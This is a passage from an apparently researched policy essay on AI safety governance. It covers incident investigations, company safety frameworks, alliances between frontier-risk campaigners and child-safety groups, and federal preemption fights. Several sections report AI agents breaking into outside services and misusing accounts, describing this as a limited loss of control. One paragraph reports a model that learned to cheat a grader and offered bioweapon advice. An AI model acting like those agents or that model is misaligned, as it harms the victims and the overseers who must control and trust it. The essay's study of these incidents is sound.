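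It could also have told all developers to search their records at the same time and for the same things. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's statement and found three incidents within a day, so the search was not especially difficult. But Anthropic missed a set of records containing the fourth incident. It later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A common search standard would let outsiders compare results. Such a body would also have given the services that the agents misused one place to ask for help. OpenAI alone found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack.

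GIFCT's procedure would have been less useful for discovering the incidents. An attacker's video is public, but the evidence of these break-ins was in private records, and the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. GIFCT's members also respond to videos that other people made, whereas a board of AI companies might have to decide whether to raise an alarm about one of its own members, which would have a vote.

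GIFCT does not investigate why an attack happened, either, and such investigation may be the most important job after an AI incident. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work at its offices for six days, and they examined about 1,300 records. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the affair. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without acknowledgement. It also admits considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

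The investigation was valuable despite these terms because it corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. But it could not establish why warning signs in May had not reached the right people, which was outside its scope. Anthropic later gave METR broader access for an initial eight weeks, including permission for employees to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst. Unless a law requires this, each company will keep setting its own terms.

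### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework that sets out which risks from its models would be intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sorts risks into tiers under four headings: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

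The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, using a panel of seven experts. The institute is itself a campaigner. It organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. The panel also includes the founders of two advocacy groups. The grades for safety frameworks are more useful than the overall grades here, because they cover a narrower question:

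| Company | Signed in Seoul | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | D- |
| Mistral AI | Yes | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F |

Signing did not reliably predict what a company did next. More than two years later, the institute found no published framework at Z.ai and was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The four companies with the best grades all belong to the Forum, but this may be because careful companies are more likely to join. The grades cover evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so they do not reflect the break-ins.

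The promise to stop has weakened most. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A developer that stops work on its best model may lose its place in the market, so the pledge is closer in cost to Do Not Track than to PhotoDNA.

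Companies have nevertheless slowed down to fix specific failures. After the break-ins, OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until it had new precautions in place. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume, although the Seoul frameworks were supposed to tie that decision to a published standard.

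SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force, because large developers must publish one, and CalMatters reports that the state can fine a company for violating its own. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. The institute already complains that some frameworks lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who can stop a release. Thorn's principles at least set the same terms for every signatory.

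### What the model does not reach

A shared list doesn't help prevent failures that nobody has catalogued. Anthropic admitted that before the incidents it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave signs of being both simulated and real and had no solution within its bounds. It has since added one to its tests. Safety engineers in most industries learn from failures in this way, which works well as long as the first failure is survivable, but campaigners on frontier AI risk fear that it might not be.

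Most of the earlier safeguards also operate where something passes from one party to another. Platforms check pictures at upload, and manufacturers check DNA orders before shipping. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started inside OpenAI, before any release, so there was no such checkpoint. SB 53 covers a little of what happens inside companies. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. But officials receive only these summaries and have no direct view of the models.

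None of the six coalitions tried to slow down a whole industry, either. Anthropic says a company can pace its own development alone, but pacing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry. A private agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break competition law. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. Norms usually spread because somebody adopts them first, but here every company is waiting for the others.

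The hardest problem is harm that a single non-participating developer could cause. If platforms that carry 90 per cent of uploads adopt hash matching, they will screen most copies of a listed image. Partial adoption can help much less when a single failure could be catastrophic. In an invented example, nine careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous loss of control in a given year, and a tenth, careless one has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27 per cent. Making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would reduce it only to 20 per cent.

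IFP's argument that DNA screening can deter attackers without covering every supplier doesn't help with this. It assumes that attackers don't know which suppliers screen, but a developer losing control of its own model isn't choosing a target. The number of possible non-participants is also growing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to a demonstration at the University of Toronto in June 2026, in which publicly available models running on local computers powered a self-spreading program that adapted to each new device. They want independent incident reporting to cover open models and agents as well as the largest developers.

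Defenders of the single-harm model can reply that these objections mostly concern loss of control, and that misuse fits the model much better. Biological misuse involves a human wrongdoer, recognised lists of dangerous pathogens, and existing laws against the weapons. An AI company's filter can also help without being perfect, because the attacker has to get past other safeguards too. Someone who gets instructions from a chatbot may still need to order DNA. Companies have less reason to resist, because refusing a few dangerous requests has little effect on their business.

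This reply is largely right, although open models weaken it, and the two kinds of risk overlap. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, the model was willing to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Loss of control is also no longer wholly hypothetical, because the break-ins were a limited form of it, with identifiable victims and records that investigators can study. Campaigners can therefore already demand compulsory reporting and independent investigation of loss of control, even though no shared list or filter is likely to prevent it.

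## Whether frontier AI campaigners gain from alliances with single-harm groups

Compulsory reporting and independent investigation of AI incidents would need legislation, and campaigners on frontier AI risk have few supporters to press for it. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the race to build more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Child-safety groups have bereaved parents who testify to legislators, and have helped pass several laws. Some frontier campaigners want to join forces with these groups, while others expect their own cause to disappear if they do.

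### The premises of an alliance

The case for an alliance depends on four premises:

1. Protecting children from AI has wide public support.
2. That support gets politicians to discuss AI safety.
3. The audits and transparency that child-safety groups win can also reduce frontier risk.
4. Attention to children does not come at the expense of attention to catastrophe.

Polls confirm the claim about public support. Transformer cites surveys in which 90 per cent of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78 per cent of Britons wanted safety checks on AI products before children could use them. But support for regulating AI in general is about as wide. In the British survey *UK Compass*, 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and only 10 per cent were confident in voluntary industry guidelines. Frontier campaigners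 can therefore show that the public agrees with them without help from child-safety groups, but they are short of people who will act on that agreement. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the research group Social Change Lab, calls this shortage a "mobilization gap".

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer that concern for children had brought safety into AI politics, which had mostly been about winning a race against China. The hearings, lawsuits and state laws on chatbots support his claim. But legislators who take up AI because of children may work only on child safety. In summer 2026 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session planned for AI legislation because he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

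Whether safeguards for children would reduce other risks depends on the kind of safeguard. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, distinguishes between regulating harms and regulating the process by which companies build their products. She prefers to regulate the process, because that can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. She also points out that adults are just as vulnerable as children to a chatbot's flattery. Some of the measures that child-safety groups have sought carry over much better than others:

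| Measure | Use for children | Use against frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks and parental controls | Give minors a safer version of the product | Almost none |
| Limits on flattery | Make it harder for a chatbot to encourage a dangerous plan | Some protection for adults against manipulation |
| Tests before release | Find harmful replies | Useful if the tests also cover weapons and hacking, but they miss models that a company uses only internally |
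| Independent audits | Check whether the protections work | Train auditors and establish their right of access, but frontier risks need different tests |
| Incident reports | Record deaths and serious self-harm | Useful only if the law also covers events such as break-ins |

Weiss hopes for broader testing that requires companies to ask what harm their products could do and how to prevent it. He thinks this would also help with risks such as chemical and biological weapons. But California's legislators cut the safety audits from AB 1064, the part of the bill that frontier campaigners had most to gain from. A single-harm group can therefore win its main demand even if the provision that frontier campaigners joined to support is removed.

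Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would start with federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies, with risks to children as one subject within them. Brundage worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Separate laws could place conflicting demands on developers and still leave gaps. A general law would avoid this, but Congress has not passed one, and the alliance's supporters would reply that a patchwork is better than nothing.

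They also expect narrow laws to grow. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder new to the field, gives Britain's Online Safety Act as the model. Campaigners won wide support for the Act by focusing on children, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots and added a 48-hour removal rule. Frontier AI campaigners are counting on the same kind of expansion that critics of hash matching fear. So far, though, the Act has been extended to similar harms, such as intimate images and chatbots that talk to children. Extending it to an AI company's internal tests would be a much larger step. The founder calls the link between narrow victories and frontier safeguards unproven.

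### Whether one fear crowds out another

Researchers have tested the remaining premise mostly in reverse. Critics of the frontier campaign have long argued that talk of existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity, distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

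Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The table gives the average change among people who had read about existential risks, compared with the control group:

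| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The increases in the top row remained significant after the correction in both experiments. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction therefore seems to make people more worried about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms.

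For an alliance to work, hearing about children's safety must leave people at least as worried about catastrophe as before. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read about immediate harms, but they report in detail only the effects of the existential headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from their work that one should normally assume claims that one worry distracts from another are false. That is reasonable for members of the public, who can worry about several things at once without having to choose between them. It is less convincing for a Senate committee with time for one bill before the summer recess. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open how institutions divide their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

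### Which harms move people to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction scored lowest on the resulting index, at 14 out of 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and harm to human relationships 38. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded action as well as stated willingness.

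The scores seem to be relative, with the most mobilising harm set at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. The trial is good evidence that extinction is a poor opening message for the British public. It is much weaker evidence for an alliance with child-safety groups, because it had no separate category for harm to children. The nearest category, harm to relationships, scored only moderately well. Taken literally, the ranking favours an alliance with people who object to data centres.

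Trippenbach and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an earlier study that did include messages about children, tested messages on 1,063 people. It found that jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The two studies differ on which message works best, perhaps because they grouped the harms differently, but extinction came last in both. Frontier campaigners can be fairly confident that they need another message, but much less confident about which one.

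People's behaviour outside surveys suggests the same thing. About 300 people attended the largest protest held by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, in London in February 2026. At around the same time, more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition that stopped a data centre. This common comparison exaggerates the gap, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. Still, the petitioners had a specific demand that a local authority could grant, whereas people who march against extinction have no comparable way to tell whether it helped.

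Drawing attention to a present harm helps frontier campaigners only if some of that attention carries over to their own concern. The most direct evidence comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. In July and August 2026, the firm played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions by turning a dial. One sequence worked with all four groups. It began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and ended with future catastrophes. The break-in gave the audience a real event between the harms they already knew and those they might otherwise have dismissed as science fiction. But focus groups are small, and a favourable dial reading doesn't show that someone would write to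 a senator. Social Change Lab acknowledges a similar weakness in its Manifund proposal, where it notes that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

Partisanship could undo these gains. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, whose measures included whether participants signed petitions on Change.org. The paper concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Alliances with child-safety groups carry less of this risk than most, because conservative family groups and liberal consumer groups both campaign on the issue.

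### One movement or many groups

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes the most detailed case against a broad campaign. He argues that a movement's supporters commit themselves to a few simple demands and judge the movement by its progress on them, so they tend to regard any change of demand as a betrayal. But frontier campaigners have to keep changing their demands because the technology changes. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would by now be demanding something unworkable.

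Frontier AI campaigners also have no public measure of success. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could follow the number of deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as hostility to technology companies, until frontier risk is one of its minor concerns. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with popular laws that do nothing about catastrophe.

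Leicht also worries about reputation. Officials take public concern seriously when they believe it is spontaneous, and they may dismiss all of it if they find that AI safety funders organised part of it. Experts' reputations may also suffer because of what activists say. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had this problem after hiring the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, it parted ways with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

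Even so, Leicht does not oppose working with single-harm groups, but he objects to merging them into a single AI safety movement. He recommends narrow organisations that can credibly represent one constituency, such as Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation about CSAM. These groups can support frontier campaigners in one dispute and ignore them in the next.

But his worry about hidden sponsors also applies to narrow groups. Funders of frontier safety who quietly set up a parents' group would deserve the same reaction OpenAI got for its child-safety coalition. An open agreement between independent organisations carries less risk because there is no hidden sponsor to expose.

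Advocates of a broad coalition think Leicht underestimates what frontier campaigners would lose by staying out of it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the constituencies which organise will shape the result. If frontier campaigners stay away, legislators will leave their concerns out. McCoy sees jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as symptoms of one problem, a few executives and investors whom nobody can hold to account. That gives supporters a common opponent but not an agreed policy. Breaking up the largest AI companies, for example, might satisfy many people in such a coalition but leave more developers racing one another.

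Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggests that a common aim would hold a coalition together. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she explains that the climate movement can include groups with very different methods because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. AI campaigners have no equivalent aim. A Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) calls existing AI protests "disparate and localized". Rogers thinks the groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, doubts it. He expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject to overwhelm such an alliance, and mentions disputes over how much water data centres use.

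PauseAI's American branch accepts anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. A frontier campaign could do the same with child-safety groups, asking them to support a specific measure, such as independent testing before release, without asking them to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

Some evidence also suggests that frontier campaigners can persuade legislators without allies. ControlAI, a British group with three full-time staff, has persuaded more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament to support AI safety measures publicly, using the risk of extinction as its main argument. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group with eight other British campaigns and credits it with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. This fits Leicht's view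 that expert advocacy still works. But politicians risk little by signing a statement. They are harder to persuade when a company or a government lobbies against a binding law, because they then have to weigh that pressure against the number of voters who would notice.

### Preemption as the test

American frontier AI campaigners have won most of their binding rules in the states. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York adopted its own frontier law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first requirement for annual independent audits. Congress could suspend all three through preemption, by passing a national law that overrides them. Each time Congress has considered preemption, child-safety groups have had to decide whether to defend rules that have little to do with children.

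In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups opposed it, as did many state officials. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Companies could have used that condition to challenge almost any child-safety law in court. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

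Child-safety groups were only part of that opposition. Leicht gives much of the credit to the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and to Blackburn, who convinced other Republicans that the public resentment was real. Frontier campaigners still benefited, because the vote left California free to pass SB 53 that September. But Blackburn's objection to preemption was conditional. She had said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed national protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors.

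The White House later adjusted its offers accordingly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and tied some federal funding to whether states had such laws. The order also asked officials to draft a national law that would override state rules but leave child-safety laws in place. In June 2026 the White House offered more. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that would bar states from regulating AI for three years. In return, Congress would adopt the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn led the work on the text.

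| Proposal | State AI laws | What it offered on child safety | What it offered on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years, later reduced to five | A conditional exemption | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits now, a national law later | An exemption from the planned law | No exemption |
| White House package, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Two national laws that campaigners had wanted | None of the three bills concerns it |
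| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | Unclear without a published text | A duty to prevent catastrophe, and a power to block models |

Exempting child-safety laws from preemption weakens allies whose laws are not exempt, because they can no longer point to the best-known victims. Senators who voted against the moratorium could say they were protecting children. If child-safety laws are exempt, senators have to defend SB 53 on its own merits, and few voters have heard of it. The June package went further by giving child-safety groups a reason to want preemption to pass. Free-speech groups objected to the package, but mainly because of how the online safety bills would affect speech.

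The Senate draft tempted the frontier campaigners in the alliance. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan, who relays a Reuters report, it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Frontier campaigners have sought a power like this for years. But the draft would override state AI laws, and it was unclear whether Adam's Law and similar protections for children would survive. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

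Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would also have overridden some state laws. After Politico published it in October, the company conceded the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported. None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Each side can therefore be offered a law on its own harm in return for abandoning the other's. A group that expects its ally to accept such an offer has a reason to accept one first. To guard against this, the two sides could agree in advance to support only a national law that sets a minimum and lets states go further. That would be a serious commitment, because a parents' group that turned down the Kids Online Safety Act to save SB 53 would have to explain to its members why protection for their children should wait. Frontier campaigners should probably not rely on such loyalty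 from their allies unless they are ready to make a comparable sacrifice.

### What frontier campaigners now demand for themselves

Since the break-ins of July 2026, people worried about frontier risk have made several demands that do not depend on another cause. Some resemble the six single-harm campaigns much more than others:

| Demand | Who made it | What it would do | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
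| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | Have the US government back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | The years before PhotoDNA, when companies had no workable tool |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training | DNA manufacturers' request for compulsory screening |
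| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department | None of the six |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement, November | Casar | Stop developers from using AI to build better AI | The campaign against land mines |

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because it calls for a tool before asking anyone to slow down. PhotoDNA's history suggests this order is sensible, but a tool for pacing AI development would be much harder to build than PhotoDNA, because it would have to show governments what their rivals were training, and the rivals would have good reason to hide it.

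Amodei's plan is the most detailed. It would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but it rejects a general pause. Like the DNA manufacturers, Amodei is asking the government to make competitors bear the same costs as his own company, and his plan attracts the same suspicion as theirs. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. A child-safety group could most easily support the plan's outside tests and resident evaluators, because the same people could also check for risks to children.

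The Sanders and Casar bill is too broad to work like a single-harm campaign. It would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* objects that this would include existing products. Sanders urged a ban again in a Senate speech in early December, calling AI a "national emergency". A bill like this can attract attention and make narrower proposals look moderate. Rogers describes a similar effect in Britain, where the road-blocking group Insulate Britain was unpopular, but more moderate groups then made progress on home insulation.

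Casar's narrower ban on recursive self-improvement comes closest to a single-harm campaign in form. Like the land-mine campaign, it targets one practice and the few organisations that engage in it. But campaigners have no victims to point to, and the practice has no clear boundary. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a law would have to state how much help is too much. The ban would also interfere with the companies' main business, the same problem that defeated Do Not Track.

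Biological misuse fits the pattern better than any of these. Cruz has said that his work with Thune and Klobuchar concerns catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Legislators can agree on such risks without settling whether superintelligence is possible. The campaign for DNA screening already works on the biological threats and has the support of leading AI executives. Because the two campaigns want to prevent the same attack, a government would find it harder to satisfy one at the expense of the other. But the DNA campaign is tiny, so it can offer frontier campaigners expertise and a tested safeguard but very few votes.
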